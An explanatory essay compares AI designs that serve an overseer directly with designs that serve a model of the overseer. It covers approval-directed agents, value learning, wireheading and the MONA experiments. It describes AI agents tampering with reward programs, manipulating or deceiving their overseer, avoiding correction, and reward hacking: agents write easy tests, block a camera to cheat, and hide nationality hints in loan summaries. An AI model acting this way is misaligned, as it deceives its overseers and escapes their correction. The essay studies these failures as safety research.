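# Aligning an AI to its model of its overseer instead of the overseer

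## The overseer, the AI's model of the overseer, and the goal

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Paul Christiano, 2018) defines AI alignment as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people operating them want. Some proposals put a model of a person inside the system and make the system's goal to do what the modelled person would approve of, choose or conclude. This is attractive partly because a real person is slow to answer and easy to fool, but the model's answers can differ from the person's. Christiano, whose essays of the 2010s set out much of this approach, called the person in his examples Hugh and the AI Arthur.

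Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to free some space in the archive that holds forty years of family photographs. Arthur plans to permanently delete 40,000 near-duplicates. It has watched Hugh tidy his files for two years and predicts that he would approve. Just before the deletion starts, Hugh looks at the screen and tells Arthur to stop.

Suppose Hugh, the overseer, objects to a plan that Arthur, the AI, predicted he would approve. If Arthur's goal is to do what Hugh wants, the objection is evidence about what that goal requires, and the prediction and the plan were probably wrong. If Arthur's goal is to do what its model of Hugh approves of, the model has already approved the plan, and Arthur gives the objection as much weight as the modelled Hugh would. That might be a great deal, or none if the model is wrong about how Hugh treats objections.

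### Models, scores and Goodhart's law

An *overseer* is the person or group whose judgment the designers want an AI to serve. Arthur's *world-model* is everything it has learned that it uses to predict what happens, from how disks store files to how Hugh behaves on a Sunday. The *overseer-model* is the part of it that predicts what Hugh would want, choose or approve of. It has to contain a guess about what Hugh wants and a guess about how his wants affect what he says and does. Without the guess about his behaviour, Arthur couldn't learn anything about what Hugh wants from hearing him say "stop".

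A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Arthur rarely knows which outcome a plan will bring, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. The total is the plan's *expected score*, and Arthur picks the plan with the highest one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats most optimisation as a variant of this, in which a space of options is searched for the one that a function scores highest.

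Here is the archive example with invented numbers. Arthur thinks there is a 90% chance that Hugh cares only about space and a 10% chance that the near-duplicates matter to him. Deletion scores +10 in the first case and −50 in the second, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4. Arthur picks deletion because compressing the files scores only +3 in either case.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. For example, if an AI searches a million plans for the one that its model of the overseer rates highest, it tends to find plans that the model overrates.

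### Evidence or standard, frozen or updated

The proposals differ on two questions. The first is whether the overseer-model is evidence about Hugh or is itself the standard. With the *model as evidence*, the goal is about the real Hugh, and the overseer-model is an estimate that can be wrong. Suppose Arthur thinks Hugh would object 5% of the time if he cared only about space and 95% of the time if the near-duplicates mattered. On hearing "stop", Arthur raises the chance that they matter from 10% to about 68%. The expected score of deletion drops from +4 to about −31, which is lower than the score of compression. With the *model as standard*, the goal is whatever the overseer-model approves of, and nothing outside the model can show that it is wrong. Hugh's objection can still matter, but only through the modelled Hugh's view of it.

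Designs also differ in whether the overseer-model keeps learning from the real Hugh. An *updated model* does, while a *frozen model* stays as it was at some date. Either kind can fill either role, which makes four designs.

**A value learner that keeps asking** (evidence, updated). Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from what they say and do. Its most developed form is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in a shared environment and share one reward function, which only the human knows at the start. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies, the robot assigns probabilities to the goals the human might have and updates them after each human action. In the running example, the two stack blocks, and only the human knows the target shape. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a working assistant that helps a person build a structure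 in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is. Raters found it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate examples, and nearly as helpful as an expert human, though a Minecraft building is a much simpler goal than most of what Hugh wants.

**A value learner that has stopped learning** (evidence, frozen) still has a goal about Hugh, but its estimate of what he wants no longer changes. Engineers may have switched the learning off, or the learner may have become so sure that Hugh cannot shift its estimate enough to matter in practice. For example, if Arthur had started with odds of a million to one that the near-duplicates don't matter, the same "stop" would only lower the odds to about 50,000 to one, and Arthur would go ahead with the deletion. A learner this sure is still updating in the strict sense, but it behaves like a frozen one.

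Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes a system that learns from examples to recognise a successfully built bridge. If the recogniser that defines its goal stays fixed while the rest of the system gets cleverer, the system can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Engineers can add examples of that trick marked as failures, but they cannot list in advance every trick a cleverer system will find.

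**An agent that judges plans by its current picture of Hugh** (standard, updated). This description fits many accounts of the *approval-directed agent*, which takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after consideration. Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a human parallel in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Alex takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who prizes it. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. He doesn't, because the Hugh he imagines now is appalled by the plan, whatever the real Hugh would feel once the trick had worked. Byrnes adds in a footnote that what matters is Alex's belief that Hugh values honesty, and that whether Hugh really does is a separate question. Alex's standard is therefore his picture of Hugh. That picture may change as he gets to know Hugh better, and he then judges plans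 by the new one.

**An agent whose goal is a stored scan of Hugh** (standard, frozen). Suppose engineers could scan Hugh's brain closely enough to run it as a program, and they set Arthur's goal as whatever the program would conclude after long thought. Arthur may be very unsure what that conclusion is and may spend years working it out, but all of that learning is about the scan. What the living Hugh does after the scan matters only where it helps Arthur predict the program.

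The two designs with updated models are easy to confuse, because in both, Arthur's behaviour changes after Hugh speaks. They differ in why Arthur would ask Hugh anything. For the value learner, asking can be worth some trouble, because Hugh's answer improves the estimate and a better estimate leads to plans that achieve the goal better. The agent that judges by its current picture asks when the modelled Hugh would rate asking highly, and otherwise has no use for the answer. Its picture changes because its designers built a training process that changes it. If one of Arthur's plans would block the next round of training, Arthur judges that plan by its current picture too.

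A system's label doesn't determine which design it has. For example, an approval-directed agent is using its model as evidence if it treats its predicted rating as a guess about the rating the real Hugh would give and makes some effort to check it.

### Four events that separate the designs

| | Value learner that keeps asking | Value learner that has stopped learning | Agent judging by its current picture of Hugh | Agent whose goal is a stored scan of Hugh |
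|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role and state of the model** | Evidence, updated | Evidence, frozen | Standard, updated | Standard, frozen |
| **Hugh objects** | Arthur counts the objection against the plan and normally stops. | The estimate stays put. Arthur stops only if the old estimate already gave weight to objections. | Arthur stops if the present picture of Hugh dislikes being overruled. The next update may change the picture. | Arthur stops if the scanned Hugh would want it to. |
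| **Hugh changes his mind after learning something** | The estimate follows him, if Arthur's assumptions leave room for changes of mind. | Arthur goes on serving his earlier view. | His earlier view rules until the next update. | The goal stays the same. His new view counts only if the scanned Hugh would defer to it. |
| **Hugh is open to manipulation** | Arthur gains by steering him if his answers help to make the goal, and not if they only reveal it. | Steering his answers gains nothing. Altering his tastes can, if the estimate counts a contented Hugh as success. | The present picture judges the plan to manipulate him, and an accurate picture rates it low. | Manipulating the living Hugh gains nothing. The weak point is what Arthur shows the scanned one. |
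| **Hugh dies** | The questions end. Arthur can still learn from his letters and his friends. | Nothing changes. | The last picture stays in charge, with no Hugh to correct it. | Nothing changes. |

"Normally stops" rests on conditions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, bypassing the human, or leave the human able to switch it off. The robot has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone given two assumptions: the human is somewhat rational, and the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. A value learner that has stopped learning may well have lost the uncertainty. (The mathematics of deference comes up again where the real overseer objects.)

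The sources seem to disagree about manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) warns that when an agent learns its reward function from a person while also maximising it, the person's feedback becomes a target for optimisation. In the worst case, where the agent can push the learning process towards a reward function it prefers, it may follow a policy certain to do worse by every one of the reward functions it is learning about. *AssistanceZero*, however, argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the user's true reward function and not on the user's feedback.

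Both are right about the different setups they describe. In the usual assistance game, the human's goal is fixed before play begins, and the human's actions only reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on the environment, and learning about it resembles ordinary updating on evidence. The protection therefore comes from the goal being fixed, but real people's goals can change. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that correctly locates value in what humans want could have a motive to hand it out, because such humans are easy to satisfy.

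Treating the goal as fixed also causes a problem in the row above. If Arthur assumes that Hugh's goal never changes, Arthur will interpret a real change of mind as a mistake, or as new evidence about what Hugh wanted all along. Sometimes it is new evidence. For example, Hugh finds out that his sister wrote captions on some of the duplicates, and he would have wanted to keep those duplicates from the start had he known. But sometimes he has come to care about different things.

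The clearest case of an agent acting without correction is one whose overseer has died. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes observes that a person can take pride in doing what Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although neither is around to supervise anyone. A reader replied that nothing then grounds the approval, so no feedback corrects it if it drifts away from what is actually good. This objection applies to any frozen model, whether or not the overseer is alive. But updating the model causes problems too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that an agent that keeps learning from labels eventually runs into Goodhart's law, but if it stops, its old lessons no longer mean what they once did.

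### Identical behaviour while the model is accurate

The real Hugh would, on reflection, give plan *a* the rating *r*(*a*), and Arthur's overseer-model predicts the rating *m*(*a*). For a plan chosen today using today's model, all four designs in effect take the plan with the highest *m*(*a*). If that plan also has the highest *r*(*a*), it is the one Hugh would have picked. Hugh is then pleased and never says stop, and nothing in the results shows which of the four designs Arthur has.

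Asking many questions is weak evidence that an AI is a value learner. A value learner that is still unsure should ask more questions, but one that is already confident asks few. An agent built on a picture or a scan of Hugh will also ask many if the modelled Hugh likes to be asked.

An AI's response to its overseer's objections is also weaker evidence of its goal than it seems. Suppose a tester has Hugh interrupt a harmless job and Arthur stops. An accurate model of Hugh includes the fact that he dislikes being ignored, so an agent aligned to that model would stop as well. The test distinguishes the two designs only if the model is wrong about the interruption itself, for instance because it predicts that Hugh, on reflection, would be glad to have been overruled. A tester would have to introduce such an error or wait for one to occur.

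Training has the same limitation. Demski considers a system that learns a model of the physical world and, separately, learns from human-labelled examples which situations count as building a bridge. The intended concept fits the examples, but "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" always fits at least as well, because it also matches any labelling mistakes. More examples cannot favour the intended concept, because an example that did so would need a different label from the one people gave it. It seems to follow that if Hugh's verdicts and the overseer-model's predictions agree throughout Arthur's training, the training data alone do not determine which of the two Arthur ends up serving.

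Agreement of this kind is most likely under the conditions in which people test things, with familiar tasks, modest plans and a short search. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, under Goodhart's law, a measure can look sound while optimisation is weak, then fail with little warning once a stronger search reaches options unlike any seen before. A good record on small jobs is therefore evidence that *m* has matched *r* on small jobs, but much weaker evidence of what Arthur will do the first time the two differ.

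### Two readings of "what Hugh wants"

Philosophers have an old distinction that covers part of this. Michael Nelson (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, introduces it with a sentence from W. V. Quine: "Ralph believes that someone is a spy." The sentence can mean only that Ralph believes there are spies, which is the *de dicto* reading (roughly, "about what is said"). It can also mean that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy, which is the *de re* reading ("about the thing").

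"Arthur wants what Hugh wants" is ambiguous in the same way. On the de dicto reading, Arthur's aim is whatever Hugh wants, under that description. On the de re reading, Hugh wants some particular thing, such as apples, and Arthur wants it too. If Hugh turned out to want something else, Arthur would pursue that instead on the de dicto reading, but would still pursue apples on the de re reading.

Christiano intends his definition of alignment de dicto. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks Hugh likes them, but Hugh prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because it was trying to do what Hugh wants. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) explains that an AI aligned in this sense must have something like a hypothesis about what the human wants and act on it. An AI that simply shares the human's tastes does not qualify,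 and Carlsmith suspects that people sometimes overlook the difference.

Under this definition, an error in the overseer-model is not a failure of alignment, so Arthur could wipe the photographs by honest mistake and still count as aligned. Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible, and says that "what H wants" is even harder to define precisely than "trying". The case for the narrow definition is mostly about what happens after the mistake. An assistant with the de dicto aim has a reason to go back to the shop once it is told about the oranges. Christiano also expects it to consider before acting whether to ask, based on how much the choice matters to Hugh, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

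The value learner that keeps asking has the de dicto aim and acts on it. A value learner that has stopped learning may nominally have the same aim, but it buys apples forever, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that just wants apples. The goals of the other two designs, "whatever the scan concludes" and "whatever my present picture of Hugh approves of", are also de dicto, but they refer to a scan or picture taken from Hugh rather than to Hugh himself. So knowing that a system pursues someone's wishes de dicto isn't enough without also knowing whose wishes they are.

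Arthur can end up serving the wrong person, as well as misjudging what Hugh wants. If Arthur's goal is "do what my overseer wants", then whoever fits that description decides what Arthur should do, including someone who has taken over Hugh's account. If the goal refers to Hugh himself, Arthur has to keep identifying him correctly from its camera and microphone input.

### Every agent acts on some model

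No agent can be aimed at its overseer directly, without a model of the overseer. Arthur has only Hugh's words, clicks and silences as evidence of what Hugh wants, and has to infer the rest. Hugh couldn't replace the model by judging each plan himself, either. Byrnes estimates that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, since a person going about his day already considers several plans a second. Many of the plans would also be in terms that Hugh couldn't understand.

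*The AI is the model*, an essay on value learning, goes further and argues that to represent what a person wants, a system has to model much of how he sees the world. A man's wish to go to the gym, for example, can be described only in terms that include people, gyms and going somewhere, not in terms of his atoms. A utility function that covered his wishes over every possible history of the world would be too big to build or use, so a planner must keep consulting the model as it works. The essay concludes that there is no separate "human values" component to extract and plug in. This is probably right for an assistant with broad control over Hugh's affairs, but it is too strong for narrow tasks, since the Minecraft assistant needs only a building as its goal.

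So we can't infer much about whether a design is safe from the fact that the AI uses a model of its overseer. A human secretary also works from a model of her employer, and on most days she relies on it far more often than she asks him what he wants. When he says no, she concludes that her model of him was wrong.

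## Judging plans by a model of the overseer's approval

An AI can use its model of its overseer to guess what the overseer wants, as a secretary does with her employer. Some alignment proposals also use this model to judge the AI's plans in the overseer's place, mainly to stop the AI from tampering with whatever judges it. Abram Demski sketched the argument in 2018 in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, and Steven Byrnes restated it in 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*.

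### From tampering with a score to manipulating a person

*Wireheading* means getting a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. Demski calls it the *easy problem of wireheading* when an agent hacks the system that feeds it rewards. The *hard problem* arises when the score depends on how much a human likes the agent's plans, because the agent can usually manipulate the human's opinion too.

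The table below gives an example of both, with invented numbers. Arthur is choosing among four plans for Hugh's archive. A small program awards one point for each gigabyte freed, and Hugh rates plans from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Score the program reports afterwards | Score from the program as it is today | Hugh's rating afterwards | Hugh's rating of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete exact copies only | 20 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
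| Delete the whole archive | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the program so that it reports a million | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete nothing, and convince Hugh that Arthur has just saved his photographs from a failing disk | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If Arthur wants the highest reported score, it rewrites the program. This is a risk with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recalls an experiment in which rats that could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres forgot to eat and sleep. It also analyses a simple grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. The agent can correct this by visiting the user.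 Two other squares let it switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything.

An agent can avoid this by judging each plan with its current utility function. Demski calls such an agent an *observation-utility agent*. Suppose a reward function with settings *θ* gives a situation *s* the score *R*(*s*, *θ*). At time *k*, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ) over all later times *t*, so it can gain by changing the settings. An agent that judges by its current function instead maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *θ*ₖ), and nothing it does now can change *θ*ₖ. In the table, the plan to rewrite the program then scores zero instead of a million points.

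An agent with no motive to inflate its score can still have a motive to protect its current reward function from correction, because the function it has tomorrow will determine what it does tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that takes this into account will avoid the user in the grid world and keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always act on its current function has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Both results depend on assumptions that may fail outside a grid world. One is that nobody else reacts to the reward function itself. If other people could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

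Judging plans by the current program doesn't help Hugh much, because the program is a poor statement of what he wants. Deleting the whole archive is the best plan by the program's standard, but Hugh would rate that plan 0, so it seems better to let him do the rating.

But an agent that maximises the rating Hugh will give afterwards has a motive to manipulate him, and it picks the story about the failing disk. How it manipulates him depends on when it wants the approval. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects an AI that wants immediate approval to flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them.

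The proposed solution treats the person as the observation-utility agent treated the program. Arthur judges each plan by how much Hugh would approve of it now, before it has affected him. Hugh would reject the failing-disk plan if someone described it to him today, even though he would be grateful once it had worked. The honest plan is the only one in the table that scores above zero this way.

The two moves are not quite parallel, because a program that counts gigabytes gives the same answer however anyone words the plan, while Hugh's answer depends on how the plan is described to him. If Arthur describes it as "reassure Hugh about the disk", today's Hugh might well approve. So the argument works only if Hugh understands what the plan involves and judges it before it changes him.

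In the last step, Arthur uses a learned model of Hugh, since Hugh can't judge every plan himself. Demski leaves open how people could trust this model and how such an agent could compete with agents that plan ahead. The problem of trust weakens the argument's conclusion. Today's Hugh would reject the plan to deceive him, but that protects him only if the model predicts his rejection, and a planner that searches hard enough may find plans that the model scores highly but Hugh would reject.

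### Christiano's rule and his claims for it

Paul Christiano's rule for such an agent predates Demski's argument and comes from the 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a former website for explaining technical ideas. Arthur estimates the rating *r*(*a*) that Hugh would give each possible action *a* if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*r*(*a*)]. In the simplest version, Arthur asks a question-answering system what rating Hugh would give, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

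The rating is hypothetical, so the real Hugh doesn't need to be present when Arthur acts. The rule also applies to one action at a time. Arthur does not choose today's action to raise the ratings of tomorrow's actions, so Arthur has no reason to try to win Hugh over gradually.

Christiano claims that a design like this fails gracefully. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and would only skim proposed actions. Arthur, the AI, then does sloppy work, and Hugh soon notices. But a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh would fix it. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano compares the right behaviour to a point inside a huge crater of behaviours that are good enough. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that Hugh doesn't want Arthur to kill him. An AI whose picture of Hugh is roughly right will also ask him what to do and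 avoid manipulating him, and Christiano expects this to correct the remaining errors over time.

This is convincing for errors that make Arthur lazy or vague. It is less convincing if the overseer-model is accurate almost everywhere but wildly overrates a few strange actions, since Arthur looks for the highest-rated action and may find one of these. For some of these cases, Christiano suggests that Arthur's internal steps could follow the same rule, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that he would mistakenly rate highly, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. That seems right if the internal ratings are accurate, but they also come from an overseer-model, and errors there would matter just as much.

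Christiano's second claim is that approval-direction avoids *lock-in*, meaning early design decisions that nobody can reverse later. An AI with the wrong goal might never correct it. Its designers might also lock in bad starting assumptions, or a bad attitude towards infinite quantities, without noticing. An approval-directed agent can change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change. It can also look for its own flaws if he wants it to. Christiano writes that in a situation nobody foresaw, the agent does whatever we most approve of. More precisely, it does whatever it predicts we would most approve of, and it has the least evidence for that prediction in unforeseen situations. If its model is also wrong about Hugh's attitude to corrections, the error can become locked in.

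Christiano does not claim that the rule makes Arthur's actions optimal. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so whichever of them has worse judgment limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, for example, the rule has Arthur play moves that Hugh would think are good, when it should play moves that are good.

### The bridge that might collapse

The rule's results also depend on how Hugh gives ratings. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance the bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

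Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing the bridge is best if it is safe, and taking a detour is best if it isn't. The expected rating is therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour. Arthur drives onto the bridge, although no sensible person would accept a 1% chance of death to save a few minutes.

Arthur has predicted Hugh correctly, but these ratings show only which action is best, not how bad the others are. The rule therefore selects the action most likely to be best, so Arthur would cross even if it thought the chance of collapse was 49%.

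One solution is for the ratings to reflect the stakes. Say Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and the detour has 0.9, so Arthur takes the detour. With these ratings, Arthur would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about one in a thousand.

The other solution is for Hugh to rate the decision based on what Arthur knew at the time. He would give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and that both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

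Hugh can also use the ratings to make Arthur more cautious about its model of him. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes want Arthur to consult the real Hugh even though Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur then also asks when it is sure of the answer but wrong. This helps only if the overseer-model has learned to predict that Hugh wants to be consulted.

### Human pride as a working case

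Byrnes doubts that the training methods Christiano proposed would work well, but he thinks that an approval-directed agent may still be viable without them. His evidence is the example of Alex, who imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan to deceive him. This imagined Hugh judges plans before Alex acts on them, as the overseer-model is supposed to do. If this happens in human brains, it is compatible with general intelligence, and researchers can study how it works.

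Byrnes attributes it to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls *Approval Reward*. In his account, people enjoy thinking that someone they admire feels good when thinking about them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that this feeling spreads from real conversations to imagined ones, so people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. By contrast, he expects that if a robot's owner secretly presses a plain reward button whenever the owner sees it following the rules, the robot will learn to want the owner to notice it following them. He thinks the difference is that Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as to what other people see.

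The brain mechanism is still a hypothesis. In the everyday example, imagining Hugh's disapproval strongly discourages Alex from deceiving him but doesn't rule it out. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweighed the imagined disapproval. Byrnes also writes that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

By July 2026 he had more specific doubts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he asks whether people are honest only because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out. A very powerful AI could be sure that nobody would find out, and then nothing would stop it from lying. But he also dreads getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident. He concludes that what he cares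 about is being honest, and that motives like this can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

He describes two routes to taking pride in a trait, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine experts, so he becomes one. On the *desire-first* route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and is then proud to be like them.

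The person-first route is the natural one for an approval-directed agent, but Byrnes doubts that it leads to honesty. Engineers could choose whose approval the AI wants, but they would have little control over how it learns to get that approval. Suppose Arthur learns from a thousand occasions on which Hugh expressed approval, and Arthur was honest on some of them. Byrnes thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, mostly because how Arthur comes across helps predict what Hugh does next. Engineers might try to stop this kind of learning after Arthur has become honest and before it discovers that deception also works, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

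This objection matters because Demski's argument starts from an agent that already judges plans by what today's Hugh would think of them. If Byrnes is right, training on a person's approval may instead produce an agent that wants the person to end up approving, the kind that tells Hugh about the failing disk.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He thinks an AI that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things might come to take pride in honesty and clear explanation. He bases this partly on his own temperament, says his understanding of one of the mechanisms is hazy, and describes his preference as a gut feeling. This route also departs somewhat from approval-direction, since the AI's standard would come largely from what it enjoys. He tentatively favours an AI that cares about the truth and will keep disagreeing with people over the kind of helpful assistant Christiano had in mind.

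### Training agents on approval of single steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested part of the idea with a training method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), whose aim they say resembles that of Christiano's approval-directed agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow at every later step, whereas MONA gives it credit only for the reward at its own step. That reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it has no incentive to learn plans whose steps don't look useful to the overseer.

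In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that bad code could pass. MONA used the same feedback and produced a model that earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by tests it had not seen.

Another experiment used a grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA never cheated.

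The benefit depended on the overseer judging each step without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on how the task turned out when a frozen model finished it. The task was to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The agent learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on those hints. This supports Demski's move from approval afterwards to approval beforehand, at least for schemes that take several steps.

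MONA does nothing to discourage schemes that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at any given step a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval it receives at that step. For example, it has an incentive to write a misleading sentence if that sentence would make the rater approve. The hard problem of wireheading therefore remains within a single step.

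These experiments also provide little evidence about using a learned substitute for the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer made of two models, one predicting whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would cheat. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely manages the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

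### Ideas that Hugh does not understand

Demski's other open problem is whether an agent like this can be as capable as its rivals. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The modelled Hugh doesn't know what that means, so he can't tell whether the plan is good.

When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would struggle to learn such a move and perhaps never could, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value. They accept this limitation in some cases. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the score may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score might be brilliant or might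 be exploiting a flaw in the score, and people can't always tell which.

Christiano concedes that agents of this kind have only as much foresight as their user, which he says is partly why they are robust. But he thinks the user only has to be "within striking distance" of the AI. For instance, it is fine if a person needs a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in a few seconds.

He also points out that the modelled Hugh can have far more time than the real one. In principle, Arthur could predict what Hugh would say about plasma resonances after a year of studying physics. This answers the objection that Hugh doesn't know the words, but it makes the prediction much harder to check, because nobody has seen Hugh after that year. Christiano prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours, since long reflection might change his priorities as well as his knowledge. A few hours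 would be enough for the photo archive, but probably not for a new branch of physics.

A different reply is to have Hugh judge smaller steps. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of rating the final move. Christiano argues that if Arthur makes billions of small choices and the modelled Hugh thinks carefully about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. This should work best where people can recognise a sensible step without knowing where it leads, as a chess player can often see that a line is worth exploring. It also gives up some of the protection. Christiano accepts that such a system may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, so Hugh might not understand the result even if he would approve of every step.

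Christiano would also let Hugh use other AIs and powerful computers, or hand the judging over to people he trusts. But these helpers might answer a slightly different question from the one Hugh meant to ask. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market in which traders bet on how much reward the agent's loan summary will earn. Some traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that it comes from cheating. The overseer would then approve the cheating without knowing about it.

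Arthur might instead explain the idea to the modelled Hugh. A reader of Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the modelled person understands, since even an unfamiliar concept in physics must come from simpler ones. This would probably help when Arthur is trying to inform Hugh. But an explanation that Arthur chooses for the rating it earns is an attempt to persuade, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step cheating more likely.

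Another reader suspected that people have the same difficulty, and that the cleverest are drawn to fields like mathematics, where others can check their work. If so, human pride doesn't show that the problem can be solved. Byrnes replied that he had meant something narrower, since an imagined Jesus can guide a physicist's conduct without assessing his work on string theory. That suggests a more modest use for the modelled Hugh, who could reject a plan because it involves lying to him while another part of Arthur judges the physics. He would still miss the danger in a plan that involves no deception but is dangerous because of its physics.

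## Defining the goal by an idealised or simulated human

Two years before he proposed approval-directed agents, Paul Christiano considered giving the modelled person almost unlimited time to think. The AI's goal would be whatever that person concluded, so the standard would be a frozen model.

The reference entry *Indirect normativity* uses the term for attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* of 2004, in which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The appeal is that programmers don't have to settle ethics first. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* points out that designers who specify an AI's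 ethics directly must be able to anticipate every philosophical problem it will ever face.

### Christiano's 2012 definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely, using one person instead of all humanity. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the construction, and Christiano adds details in the discussion *What is paul-boxing?* With Hugh as the person, it goes like this:

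1. Engineers collect high-resolution data about Hugh. In one version he sits in a box while they record everything that reaches him and everything he does in response.
2. They define the simulated Hugh as the simplest program that matches the data. If *x* is the record of inputs and *y* the record of outputs, he is the shortest program *p* for which *p*(*x*) = *y*. Nobody has to find this program, because the definition already fixes which one it is.
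3. The definition places the program in an imaginary situation that favours good thinking. The simulated Hugh has a vast amount of computing power and can copy himself, so he could set a thousand copies to work on ethics for a thousand years.
4. When he has finished, he reports a utility function.
5. Arthur, the AI, tries to score as highly as possible on that function, using its best guess about what the function is.

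Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. But he described it as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that, unlike "free as much disk space as possible", would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

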